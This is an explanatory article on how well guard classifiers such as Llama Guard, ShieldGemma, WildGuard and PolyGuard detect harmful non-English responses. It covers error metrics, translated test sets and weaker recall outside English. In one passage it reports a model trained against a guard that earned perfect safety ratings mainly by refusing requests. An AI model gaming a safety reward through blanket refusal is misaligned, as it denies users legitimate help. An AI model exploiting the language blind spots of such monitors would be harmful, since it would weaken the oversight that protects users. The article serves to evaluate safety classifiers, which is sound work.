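# Accuracy of guard models at labeling non-English model responses as harmful

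## What a guard model decides and how its errors are counted

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and labels part of it safe or unsafe. Companies run guards next to their chatbots to stop harmful text before anyone sees it. Researchers use them to score safety tests with thousands of stored replies, because paying people to read every reply would cost too much. Developers trained some of the best-known guards only on English text, but the assistants these guards check answer in dozens of languages. A guard might catch a dangerous answer in English and let the same answer through in Thai. It might also block harmless Thai replies. These two errors have different consequences, and some common ways of scoring guards don't distinguish between them.

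### The input and the verdict

Many guards broadly resemble Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's input as a block of text with four parts. The first is the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is a set of guidelines, which lists numbered harm categories (a harm taxonomy) and describes in plain language what is and isn't allowed under each. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the format of the answer. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it adds a line with the codes of the categories that the text violates.

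Whether a reply counts as harmful depends heavily on the guard's taxonomy. Under the 2023 guidelines, if a user hints at self-harm, even a wholly supportive reply is unsafe unless it links to health resources. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, for a later version, lists a category for specialized medical, legal or financial advice. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines six harm types for Google's guard, which include profanity, absent from Meta's list, but not specialized advice. Two guards can therefore label the same reply differently even when each applies its own taxonomy correctly.

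Behind the one-word verdict there is a number. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, so a developer can read off how probable "unsafe" was as the first word and treat that as a score between 0 and 1. The developer then picks a threshold, and the guard calls a response harmful when its score lies above it. ShieldGemma works slightly differently: it answers Yes or No to the question of whether a text violates one particular policy. In the setting that Zeng and colleagues tested, the score is

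score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

They base the overall verdict on the highest score across the harm types. They also warn that the guard may be overly cautious and advise developers to adjust the threshold to suit their own use.

### Judging the response, with the request as context

Inan and colleagues illustrate the task with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that answers "Go to the zoo, steal one." The question is harmless but the answer recommends theft, so the correct labels are "safe" for the prompt and "unsafe" for the response, in the category of criminal planning.

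In the reverse case, the user asks how to steal a tiger from a zoo and the assistant declines to help, so the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe. A guard that gave each response the same label as its prompt would mislabel the response in both conversations.

Prompt classification means judging the request, and response classification means judging the assistant's reply. Response classification also needs the request as input, because a reply like "twice that amount should be enough" is harmless after a question about flour but could be lethal after one about sleeping pills.

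Whether the assistant refused is a separate question from whether its reply is harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks "How to kill a Python process?", which means how to stop a computer program. An assistant that mistakes this for a violent request and refuses is unhelpful, but neither the refusal nor a correct answer is harmful. A model can also get a high safety score by refusing nearly everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a small model trained with a reward only for output that a guard labeled safe. A second guard then rated 100% of the model's replies safe, largely because the model was refusing requests.

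People don't find response classification easy either. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,725 English conversations, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.50 on whether the response was harmful, 0.55 on whether the request was harmful, and 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal. A guard's score on requests is thus poor evidence of how well it judges responses.

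### The guards

A handful of guards come up repeatedly in tests outside English, and response classification is a built-in task for all of those described here.

Meta's Llama Guard 3, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, whose count roughly measures its size). Meta trained it for eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama Guard 4 followed in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. It has 12 billion parameters and can also judge images. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists the same languages as Llama Guard 3.

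Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues trained it mostly on synthetic data, which language models wrote in English only. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, released WildGuard a month earlier. WildGuard has 7 billion parameters and labels three things at once, namely whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Its training examples, about 87,000 in total, are also in English.

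In *PolyGuard* (2025), Kumar and Jain of Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues machine-translated that English data and added real multilingual conversations, for a total of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. They trained guard models of 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on these examples.

Qwen3Guard, also from 2025, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It supports 119 languages and dialects, but for most of them it has to rely on what its base model, Qwen3, had already learned. According to the breakdown in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Chinese and English make up nearly half of the training data, and response examples from all languages outside the thirteen largest make up 1.58% of the total. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ. These cases count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

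Not every multilingual guard covers responses: the makers of HaloGuard 1.0 state on its card, *HaloGuard1 Gen 4B*, that it checks requests only.

Coverage is sparse beyond the major languages. PolyGuard's 17 languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa and only Hindi and Thai from South and Southeast Asia. Most of the missing languages, such as Burmese, Swahili and Igbo, are lower-resource, meaning little text is available for training models.

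### Counting the errors

To measure a guard, testers take responses that already carry a correct label and compare the guard's verdicts with those labels. Suppose a test holds 100 harmful and 500 safe responses. Guard A flags 60 of the harmful ones and 10 of the safe ones. Guard B is more suspicious, and flags 90 and 65. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Formula | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
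| True positives (TP): harmful and flagged | count | 60 | 90 |
| False negatives (FN): harmful, not flagged | count | 40 | 10 |
| False positives (FP): safe but flagged | count | 10 | 65 |
| True negatives (TN): safe, not flagged | count | 490 | 435 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 90% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 40% | 10% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% | 13% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 58.1% |
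| F1 | 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the guard flags. The miss rate, which papers usually call the false-negative rate, is one minus recall. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that the guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. F1, the metric that papers on guards report most, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

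Guards A and B have the same F1, but A lets through four times as many harmful replies as B, and B blocks 65 harmless replies while A blocks 10. A service for teenagers might well prefer B. A company whose customers mostly ask about invoices would probably soon turn B off because it blocks too many harmless replies.

If a single guard behaved like B in English and like A in Hindi, it would miss 10% of harmful replies in English and 40% in Hindi. Its F1 score would still be 70.6 in both languages, so a reader who saw only F1 would conclude that Hindi speakers get the same protection as English speakers. Recall and the FPR together show which kind of error the guard tends to make in each language, which F1 alone cannot.

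F1 has another awkward property, which is that it moves with the make-up of the test. Write R for recall, F for the FPR and k for the number of safe responses per harmful one. The formula then becomes

F1 = 100 × 2R / (1 + R + kF)

In the example k is 5, and the guards have the same F1. With equal numbers of safe and harmful responses (k = 1), guard A would score 74.1 and guard B 88.7. With fifty safe responses to each harmful one, which is probably nearer to everyday traffic, A would score 46.2 and B 21.4. Each guard's score changes only because the mix of responses does. It is therefore reasonable to compare F1 across languages when the mix stays the same, as it does when testers translate one English test into all of them, but comparing F1 from two unrelated tests is much less reliable.

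All the measures in the table also depend on the threshold. If a developer lowers it, the guard flags more of everything, and recall and the FPR tend to rise together. Guards A and B could even be the same model at two settings. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, takes the threshold out of the picture. Testers rank all responses by score, move the threshold down the ranking one response at a time, and note precision and recall at every step. If P<sub>n</sub> and R<sub>n</sub> are the precision and recall after step n, with R<sub>0</sub> = 0, a standard way to compute the area is

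AUPRC = Σ (R<sub>n</sub> − R<sub>n−1</sub>) × P<sub>n</sub>

The result is 1 if every harmful response ranks above every safe one. With random scores, it would roughly equal the share of harmful responses in the test, 0.17 in the example.

AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks responses, but users get only its verdicts, which also depend on the threshold. A guard could rank Thai responses perfectly and still miss most of the harmful ones if it scored Thai lower overall and the developer kept the threshold that suited English. The "optimal F1" that Zeng and colleagues report for ShieldGemma also calls for caution because it is F1 at the most favorable threshold. A developer who has to fix the threshold in advance can at best match that figure.

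### When the guard is the grader

A guard's mistake affects one reply in a live product, but in a safety test it changes what people believe about a whole model. For example, *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi et al., 2024) describes M-ALERT, a multilingual test from December 2024 with 15,000 prompts in each of five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish). Friedrich and colleagues put the prompts to about 40 language models and used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label the replies. A model's score in a language is the share of its replies that the guard labeled safe, and they call a model safe only if it scores 99% or above.

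Nobody reads most of those replies, so the guard's errors pass straight into the score. If a share h of a model's replies is truly harmful, then

share flagged = recall × h + FPR × (1 − h)

A hypothetical model gives harmful replies 10% of the time in each of two languages. The guard has an FPR of 2% in both, but its recall is 90% in the first language and 60% in the second. It will flag 10.8% of replies in the first and 7.8% in the second, so the model looks three percentage points safer in the second language only because the guard misses more harmful replies there.

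False alarms were probably rare in M-ALERT, at least for the safest models. Google's Gemma-2-9B averaged about 99% safe across the five languages, so the guard cannot have flagged much more than 1% of that model's harmless replies. Misses are harder to rule out, and they matter most for models that often give harmful replies. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, scored 68.8% safe in English and 63.4% in Italian. If the guard missed more harmful replies in Italian than in English, and false alarms were equally rare in both, the true gap was wider than the measured 5.4 points.

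Friedrich and colleagues compared the guard's labels with human ones on a random sample of 100 prompts and found a macro F1 of 84 across languages (macro F1 averages the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the safe class). They report that the guard sometimes missed unsafe replies, and they advise caution with the exact scores. But one figure for all five languages cannot show whether the guard missed more in one language than in another, which we need to know to compare languages. Four months later, Kumar and colleagues needed safety labels for real multilingual conversations. They decided against Llama Guard 3 because they said it performs poorly on multilingual text, and used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, instead.

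## How the correct labels for non-English responses are made

To measure recall and the FPR, testers need to know which responses are truly harmful. In English, they can pay people to read the responses. Doing this in sixteen more languages is expensive, so most test sets translate labeled English responses and keep the labels, which is called label propagation. This works as long as the English label was right and the translation is as harmful as the original.

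### PolyGuardPrompts

Developers comparing guards on non-English responses most often use PolyGuardPrompts, a test set that Kumar and colleagues released with their own guard. It is based on the test portion of WildGuardMix, the English dataset used to develop WildGuard. Rao and colleagues made these 1,725 synthetic conversations by generating requests with language models and sending each one to a range of models with an instruction either to comply or to refuse. They labeled the data by the majority verdict of three annotators and discarded labels on which no two agreed. They then had GPT-4 label the data and rechecked by hand the cases where it disagreed with the annotators.

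Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the conversations into 16 languages by drafting each translation, critiquing the draft's likely errors, and revising it. Each translation kept the label of the English original. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that 29,053 of the responses have a label, 1,709 in each of 17 languages, and that 16.6% of these are harmful. The 16 conversations without a response label are probably the ones the annotators couldn't agree on.

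That leaves about 284 harmful responses per language, so if a guard catches 90% of them, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about ±3.5 percentage points. Comparisons between languages are somewhat more precise, because the same responses appear in every language.

Kumar and colleagues also had people check 50 items per language. Three online annotators, fluent in both languages, rated each translation and said whether the English text and its translation were harmful. The average translation score was 81.15 out of 100, with language averages ranging from 76.4 for Japanese to 84.7 for Hindi.

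Agreement on the safety labels was much less impressive. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is how often two annotators disagree about an item, and D<sub>e</sub> is how often they would disagree if the same verdicts were assigned to the items at random. Again, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Kumar and colleagues report 0.46, and their figures for individual languages average only about 0.41. If half the verdicts are "harmful", D<sub>e</sub> is about 0.5, so an alpha of 0.46 means that two annotators disagreed on roughly 27% of the items. The annotators agreed no better on the English texts than on the translations, so the disagreement seems to come from deciding what counts as harmful rather than from the translation.

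The most reassuring result is an alpha of 0.94 between the majority label for the English text and the majority label for its translation (Japanese was the exception, at 0.76). But the same people judged both versions of each item, and someone who has just called the English text harmful will tend to call its translation harmful too, even if the translation is vague. The result is therefore good evidence that the translations seldom reversed the meaning, but weaker evidence that a Thai speaker who saw only the Thai text would choose the same label. Neither alpha measures whether the annotators agreed with the labels that guards have to match.

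The check also covered only about a dozen test responses per language, or some 200 out of more than 27,000, because Kumar and colleagues split the 50 items per language evenly between training and test data and between requests and responses.

Responses seem to be harder to translate than requests, so pooling the two could hide a problem with the responses. Kumar and colleagues used two smaller models, one of them TowerInstruct, to translate their training data, and had GPT-4o grade both models' translations of the English test set. For French, GPT-4o judged 1,499 of TowerInstruct's 1,725 translated requests "entirely correct", but only 481 of its translated responses. In all ten languages they list, the better translator had a lower share of fully correct translations for responses than for requests. They don't report these grades for GPT-4o's own translations, which make up the non-English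 test set.

### Adapting the content before translating it

A request for a fake Social Security card makes sense in the United States but not in India, even in fluent Hindi. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) describe in *CultureGuard* how they dealt with this when building NVIDIA's Nemotron safety data in English and eight other languages. A language model first picks out the samples tied to a particular culture, about a quarter of the total. A second model, Mixtral-8x22B, rewrites these in English for the target culture, for example by replacing the Social Security card with an Aadhaar card, India's identity document. Google Translate then translates all the samples.

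Models also do nearly all the labeling. The English source is Aegis 2.0, an earlier NVIDIA dataset whose annotators labeled whole conversations. A label for the whole conversation can't be used for a response that refuses a harmful request, so a jury of language models supplied the response labels (*Aegis2.0*, 2025). For the Nemotron data, Joshi and colleagues had a jury of four models relabel every adapted sample and kept only those where the majority label matched the original.

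Another filter translates each sample back into English and compares a guard's verdict on that translation with its verdict on the original. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "How do I pick a lock?", which becomes "How do I open the lock?" when translated into Hindi and back. The original is unsafe but the back-translation is safe, so the filter drops the Hindi version. They acknowledge that the error may be in the translation back into English, in which case the filter discards a good sample.

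It isn't clear how much of this filtering was applied to the test set. The main test set has 17,676 samples, exactly nine times the 1,964 in the English original, so the filters apparently didn't shrink it. Plain translations may have replaced the adapted samples that failed the filters. By the published counts, only about 3,200 of the test samples are adapted.

The same jury labeled the responses in a separate test set of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. It labeled them in English, before they were translated. Two of the four jurors, PolyGuard-Qwen and an earlier NVIDIA guard, were among the guards that Joshi and colleagues later tested on this set, so these two were scored against labels they had helped produce.

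### Writing in the target language

Speakers of a language can also write the test themselves, which avoids translation. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) does this most extensively, but only for requests. People from seven Southeast Asian countries wrote one part of the benchmark, which consists of safe and harmful requests about topics such as local festivals, taboos and politics. The benchmark's responses are in two other parts, and all of them were originally in English.

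For the general part, Tasawong and colleagues took 600 conversations from three English test sets, including WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. They translated them with Google's translation system and had fluent speakers edit every text. The editors could make the wording ruder or more natural but had to keep the meaning. Every language has exactly 251 harmful and 349 safe responses, which suggests that the labels were copied from the English originals here too.

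The cultural part involved more human judgment. The researchers and their annotators listed things one should not do in each country, and GPT-4o wrote English responses to requests that encouraged those things. Professional translators then translated the results. Four annotators labeled each conversation as safe, sensitive or harmful by local standards. The final label was the majority's choice, or "sensitive" if there was no majority. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe.

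Guards have no "sensitive" label, so Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive responses as harmful when they score response classification. By their published counts, about 85% of the "harmful" responses in the cultural part are only sensitive. A guard may therefore score low there because it does not flag replies that offend some people, rather than because it misses instructions for a crime.

The resulting test sets differ a good deal in their make-up:

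| Test set | Labeled responses per language | Share labeled harmful | Who judged the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | 1,709 | 16.6% | Three annotators, in English |
| Nemotron, main test set | About 850 | About 49% | Mostly language models, in English |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, general | 600 | 42% | Labels from the English sources |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, cultural | 215, plus 215 English originals | About 38%, including sensitive | Four annotators from the region |

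The Nemotron figures are those of its English source. Because F1 depends on this mix of harmful and safe responses, a guard that flagged every response would get an F1 of about 28 on PolyGuardPrompts and 65 on the Nemotron responses.

### What the method does to the score

None of these sets contains replies that a model wrote directly in Thai, Hindi or Burmese, which are what a guard has to judge in use. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) warns that models tested in many languages may give off-topic or incoherent answers, which are hard to rate for safety. Careful translations of fluent English don't have these problems. They may also keep English sentence patterns and English ideas of harm, which would make them easier to label for a guard trained mostly on English. If so, the tests overstate guards' accuracy outside English.

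The evidence from requests doesn't clearly support this, though it is plausible. Tasawong and colleagues found that guards did well on natively written requests when the intent was plain, and much worse on the cultural part, which was originally in English. The subtlety of the content may matter more than whether the text was written natively or translated. Testing this for responses would require native and translated responses with the same content, which none of these test sets provides.

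Translation errors can also make guards look worse. Suppose that translation turns some harmful responses into harmless ones while the label stays "harmful". If m is the share of "harmful" responses that are actually safe, R is the guard's true recall and F is its rate of flagging those safe ones, then

measured recall = (1 − m) × R + m × F

Suppose a guard model has a true recall of 90% in both English and Thai and flags 5% of safe responses. If translation has made a tenth of the harmful Thai responses safe, but they are still labeled harmful, the guard's measured recall in Thai is 81.5%. The guard appears to be 8.5 points worse in Thai, although it is equally accurate in both languages.

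Wrong English labels distort the scores themselves more than comparisons between languages, because propagation copies the errors into every language. With m at 10% in every language, a guard whose true recall is 90% in English and 70% in Thai would score 81.5% and 63.5%. Both scores are too low, but the gap between them only shrinks from 20 points to 18.

The best clue to how common wrong labels are comes from a review that Lenin and colleagues made while developing HaloGuard 2.0, a guard that checks responses word by word as a model writes them. They examined 3,107 errors by an intermediate English version of the guard and found that 19.4% involved a wrong benchmark label. Another 18.1% involved a policy disagreement, where the benchmark and HaloGuard's own rules differ on what counts as harmful. About two thirds were real mistakes by the guard. These groups overlap because some errors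 had two causes.

The audit covered only English data, with errors drawn from an internal dataset and six benchmarks. The percentages are shares of the guard's errors, so the share of wrong labels across the benchmarks could be much lower. The developers also judged the disputes by their own policy, and they had an interest in finding fault with the labels. Still, one of the six benchmarks was the WildGuardMix test set, so any wrong response label carried over from it to PolyGuardPrompts now exists in 17 languages.

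Most wrong labels may mark harmless text as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that when the same developers corrected the English request labels used to test their earlier guard, its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, while only 3% of its false alarms turned out to be labeling mistakes. If response labels have the same bias, published recall figures are somewhat too low in all languages.

The obvious remedy is to have native speakers relabel the translated responses without seeing the English. Work on a different kind of label suggests this would change some of the labels. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots react to users' factual errors, native speakers reviewed labels that a colleague had assigned from English translations. Both German annotators rejected the label "praise" for certain adjectives that had sounded like praise in English. Some safety researchers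 check labels only in English. For *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), five annotators checked response labels using English machine translations, and the researchers concede that this doesn't directly validate the original text.

### Guards trained on data close to the test

PolyGuard has an advantage on PolyGuardPrompts because most of its training data are translations of the training portion of WildGuardMix, and PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of the test portion. The two portions contain different conversations, but the same research team produced both in the same way, with the same kinds of requests and replies.

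Kumar and colleagues measured how much this helps by training one version of their 7-billion-parameter guard only on the translated data and another only on real multilingual conversations. On PolyGuardPrompts, the first had an average F1 of 85.0 and the second 64.7, with requests and responses combined. On a collection of multilingual tests from other sources, both scored 74.6.

WildGuard probably benefits as well, but mainly in English, because it was trained on the English version of the same training data. That would make its drop from English to other languages look larger than that of a guard without this advantage. NVIDIA's multilingual guard has a similar advantage on the Nemotron test sets.

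HaloGuard 2.0's multilingual version was trained on data even closer to the test, PolyGuardPrompts. Lenin and colleagues first trained it on the responses in PolyGuard's training data, after checking that these included no conversations from PolyGuardPrompts. They then collected the guard's failures on PolyGuardPrompts, generated new training examples from them, retrained the guard, and averaged the retrained model with the original. The guard's F1 on responses rose from 64.9 to 83.1, and the number of harmful responses it missed fell from 1,531 to 360.

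This is a bit like a teacher who marks a student's exam, writes exercises on everything the student got wrong, and then sets the same exam again. The student may well have learned something, but we can't tell how much from the second mark. The other guards were not prepared this way, so the 83.1 is not a fair measure of HaloGuard's lead over them. Testing all the guards on a new set of labeled responses from a different source would give a fair comparison.

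### Tests that contain only requests

Several well-known multilingual safety tests can't measure response classification because they don't include responses with safety labels. MultiJail has 315 English requests with translations into nine languages, XSafety has about 2,800 requests in each of ten languages, and Aya Red-teaming has around 900 requests in each of eight languages, written for each language rather than translated.

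*The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) used these tests and a fourth, RTP-LX, to compare five classifiers, including versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, across 18 languages. The number of harmful requests each classifier caught varied widely between languages. Vajjala states that the study did not examine the outputs of language models, so it offers no direct evidence on how well the classifiers judge responses.

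MultiJail treats all its requests as harmful, but Vajjala found that they include "Who are the people getting married?" and "What are the duties of a good wife?" Such tests are meant to show whether a model gives a harmful answer, and an innocent question can sometimes provoke one. But when MultiJail is used to test guards, calling the wedding question safe counts as an error. Kumar and colleagues ran into the same problem and had GPT-4o relabel the requests in MultiJail and XSafety before testing any guards on them.

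## What developers report for their own guards outside English

Of the three developers whose guards appear most often in tests, only Meta has published scores for labeling responses in languages other than English. Google and the Allen Institute for AI released ShieldGemma and WildGuard as English guards and gave no such scores. In Meta's in-house tests, its guards missed harmful responses far more often in other languages than in English. Meta has not released these tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the gap is due to language.

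### Llama Guard 3

The most detailed figures date from 2024 and concern Llama Guard 3, which Meta has since replaced. Meta added multilingual conversations to the training data, some from people and some synthetic, to cover the seven supported languages other than English. To lower the false-positive rate, it also added harmless multilingual conversations whose requests language models tend to refuse. Unsafe responses were scarce because models usually refuse dangerous requests. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models behind the guard, the team worded prompts so that a model would comply, then had Llama 3 label the results.

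Meta's model card gives these scores, with the other languages pooled:

| Task | Languages | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | English | 93.1% | 4.0% | 93.9 |
| Responses | Other languages | 80.5% | 3.3% | 86.2 |
| Requests | English | 94.3% | 5.7% | 94.7 |
| Requests | Other languages | 89.9% | 5.4% | 90.0 |

The guard's miss rate on harmful responses nearly triples outside English, from 6.9% to 19.5%. Its miss rate on harmful requests rises less, from 5.7% to 10.1%, so a developer who looked only at request scores would badly underestimate how much harm the guard misses in responses.

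The card also gives F1 and the FPR for each language under the label "prompt+response classification", which almost certainly means response classification, not an average of prompt and response classification. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024), a Meta paper on smaller guards, uses the term for input that contains both the user's request and the model's reply. It also lists most of the same scores beside the English response score, and adds scores for Vietnamese and Indonesian.

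Meta doesn't give recall for each language, but rearranging the earlier formula for F1 gives an estimate:

R = F1 × (1 + kF) / (2 − F1)

Here F1 is on a scale of 0 to 1, F is the false positive rate, and k is the ratio of safe to harmful responses. The pooled scores imply that k is about 1.9 outside English.

| Language | F1 | FPR | Recall (estimated, except English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 | 4.0% | 93% |
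| French | 94.3 | 3.6% | 95% |
| Indonesian | 91.5 | 4.8% | 92% |
| Vietnamese | 89.0 | 3.4% | 85% |
| German | 87.7 | 3.2% | 83% |
| Spanish | 87.5 | 2.3% | 81% |
| Italian | 87.3 | 3.8% | 83% |
| Hindi | 87.1 | 5.0% | 84% |
| Portuguese | 86.0 | 6.0% | 84% |
| Thai | 83.4 | 3.0% | 76% |

Any k between 1 and 3 would change the estimates by at most about five points. The estimates may be slightly high, since they average 84% across the seven supported languages, while the pooled recall is 80.5%. Thai still ranks last in any case, and the guard misses roughly a quarter of the harmful responses in it. Meta doesn't list Vietnamese or Indonesian as supported, but the guard has a higher F1 in both than in any supported language except English and French.

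Meta published no scores for a version trained without the harmless examples, so it is hard to tell how much they helped. Compared with Llama Guard 2, the previous version, the FPR fell from 6.2% to 3.2% in German and from 7.8% to 3.0% in Thai. But it rose from 1.2% to 3.6% in French, from 3.2% to 6.0% in Portuguese and from 0.1% to 2.3% in Spanish. F1 improved more consistently. It rose in six of the seven languages, most in Italian (from 68.1 to 87.3), and barely changed in Spanish.

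### Filtering a chatbot's replies

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports how violation and false-refusal rates changed when Meta used the guard to filter the replies of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The violation rate is how often the model gives harmful replies, and the false-refusal rate is how often it refuses harmless requests. All changes are relative to the same model without a guard.

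| Language | Change in violation rate | Change in false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% |
| German | −60% | +14% |
| Portuguese | −57% | +13% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% |
| Spanish | −50% | +10% |
| French | −45% | +4% |
| Thai | −39% | +8% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% |

If the system replaces every flagged reply with a refusal, the drop in violations equals the guard's recall on that model's harmful replies. On that assumption, the guard caught three quarters of them in English but only a third in Italian, compared with an estimated 83% in Italian on the other test. The likely reason for the lower recall is that the 405B model had already been through safety training, so the harmful replies it still gave were probably subtler than those in the other test. A guard in real use has to catch these subtler replies.

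The false-refusal column is harder to interpret because the table leaves out the starting rates. If the model already refuses a share b of harmless requests, and the guard flags a share F of the harmless answers, then

relative increase in false refusals = F × (1 − b) / b

A guard with an FPR of 1% would increase false refusals by 24% if the model already refused 4% of harmless requests, but by only 4% if it already refused 20%. The small increase in French could therefore mean that the guard flags few harmless French replies, or that the model was already refusing many harmless French requests.

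Meta also tried filtering both the requests and the replies. This removed 86% of harmful replies in English, 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian. False refusals roughly doubled in English and rose by 39% in Thai and 29% in Italian.

### Smaller versions

Meta's figures suggest that shrinking a guard to save memory can reduce its accuracy more in other languages than in English. Storing Llama Guard 3's parameters at lower precision cut its recall on responses from 93.1% to 92.5% in English and from 80.5% to 78.5% in the other languages. Meta describes the overall effect as very small.

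Fedorov and colleagues built a 440-megabyte guard that runs on an Android phone. Its F1 on responses is 90.4 in English and 78.2 in Hindi, its weakest language. Unlike the full-size guard, it also tends to have a higher false positive rate outside English. The rate is 8.4% in English and higher in six of the eight other languages, reaching 13.5% in German. Fedorov and colleagues report that the phone guard matches or beats an uncompressed guard of about a billion parameters on F1 in five of those eight languages, but their published scores show this in only four.

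### Llama Guard 4

For Llama Guard 4, Meta added multilingual training data that expert annotators had written or that came from translated English. The published scores concern output filtering, meaning that the guard labels the model's replies. Some copies of the model card have lost the column headings, but NVIDIA's copy still has them:

| Languages | Recall | FPR | F1 | Change in recall from Llama Guard 3 | Change in FPR | Change in F1 |
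|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% | 11% | 61 | +4 | −3 | +8 |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The guard's FPR is lower in the other languages (3%) than in English (11%) because it flags less of everything, and it misses more than half of the harmful replies in those languages. Suppose an English service and a multilingual one each produce 10,000 replies, of which 500 are harmful. At these rates, the guard would miss 155 harmful replies in English and 285 in the other languages, and it would block 1,045 harmless replies in English and 285 in the other languages.

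Lowering the threshold outside English might recover much of the lost recall. Suppose that the guard's scores for safe and harmful responses follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is then

d = z(recall) − z(FPR)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. This distance is about 1.72 in English and 1.70 in the other languages. The guard would then separate harmful from safe responses about equally well in both, but give lower scores overall outside English. A threshold that allowed an FPR of 11% there would raise recall from 43% to about 68%.

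Llama Guard 3's figures from 2024 suggest instead that the model separates harmful from safe responses less well outside English. The distance between its scores for the two groups falls from 3.23 in English to 2.70 elsewhere, and allowing the English FPR of 4.0% in the other languages would raise recall there only from 80.5% to about 83%. Both calculations are rough because they use averages and assume that scores follow bell curves. AUPRC for each language would give a better answer, but Meta published it only for English.

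Meta states that Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3 overall, though at least one outside test ranks Llama Guard 3 higher. Meta's own figures show an improvement on text only in English. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a guide for developers, states that the model is optimized for English text and leaves testing in other languages to developers. This advice appears in a passage on image support, so it may apply only to prompts with images.

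### ShieldGemma and WildGuard

Google reported no response accuracy outside English when it released ShieldGemma. Zeng and colleagues drew their response test from the same English data as the training set. They warn that language models may not fully grasp harm that is implicit in a culture, but their paper contains no measurements of this. Google's *Model Page* for the guard describes it as available in English and gives no scores by language. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* (2025) also describes the training data for ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images, as English only.

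The Allen Institute for AI likewise lists English as WildGuard's only language. The WildGuard paper reports scores for labeling responses on its own test and four public ones, but no results for languages other than English. Its limitations section covers synthetic data and disagreements over what counts as harmful, but not language.

Neither developer promised that its guard would work in Thai or Hindi, so a low score in either language wouldn't contradict anything they published. Both guards are built on general-purpose language models, which may have learned other languages before the safety training. Other researchers have had to measure how much of that knowledge carries over to judging responses.

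### How far to trust in-house tests

Llama Guard 3 scored much lower on Meta's later test than on its 2024 test. In 2024, its recall on responses was 93.1% in English and 80.5% in other languages. Subtracting the changes listed in the Llama Guard 4 table from Llama Guard 4's scores gives about 65% and 45% for Llama Guard 3 on the later test. Part of the drop may come from the averaging, since the later English figure gives each of 13 harm categories equal weight, however rare it is. The later test may also be harder, but nobody outside Meta can check because the data are private.

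Meta's English score gives each harm category equal weight, while its multilingual score is an average over seven languages. The 26-point gap in Llama Guard 4's recall therefore reflects a difference in method as well as in language. The multilingual recall of 43% could mean 43% in each of the seven languages, or 50% in six and almost 0% in the seventh.

A related problem is that the non-English part of the 2024 test is probably not a translation of the English part. The published scores imply 1.3 safe responses per harmful one in English and 1.9 in the other languages, but a direct translation would keep the same ratio. Some languages may therefore have easier examples than others, which could explain why Llama Guard 3 did better in French than in English. Llama Guard 2, which came before Meta added the multilingual training data, also did better in French (91.1, against 87.7 in English),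 and French was GPT-4's best language after English.

Meta hasn't disclosed how many examples it used to produce these figures, so their margin of error is unknown. If it used 100 harmful responses per language, a recall of 83% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points, and the differences between German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish could easily be due to chance.

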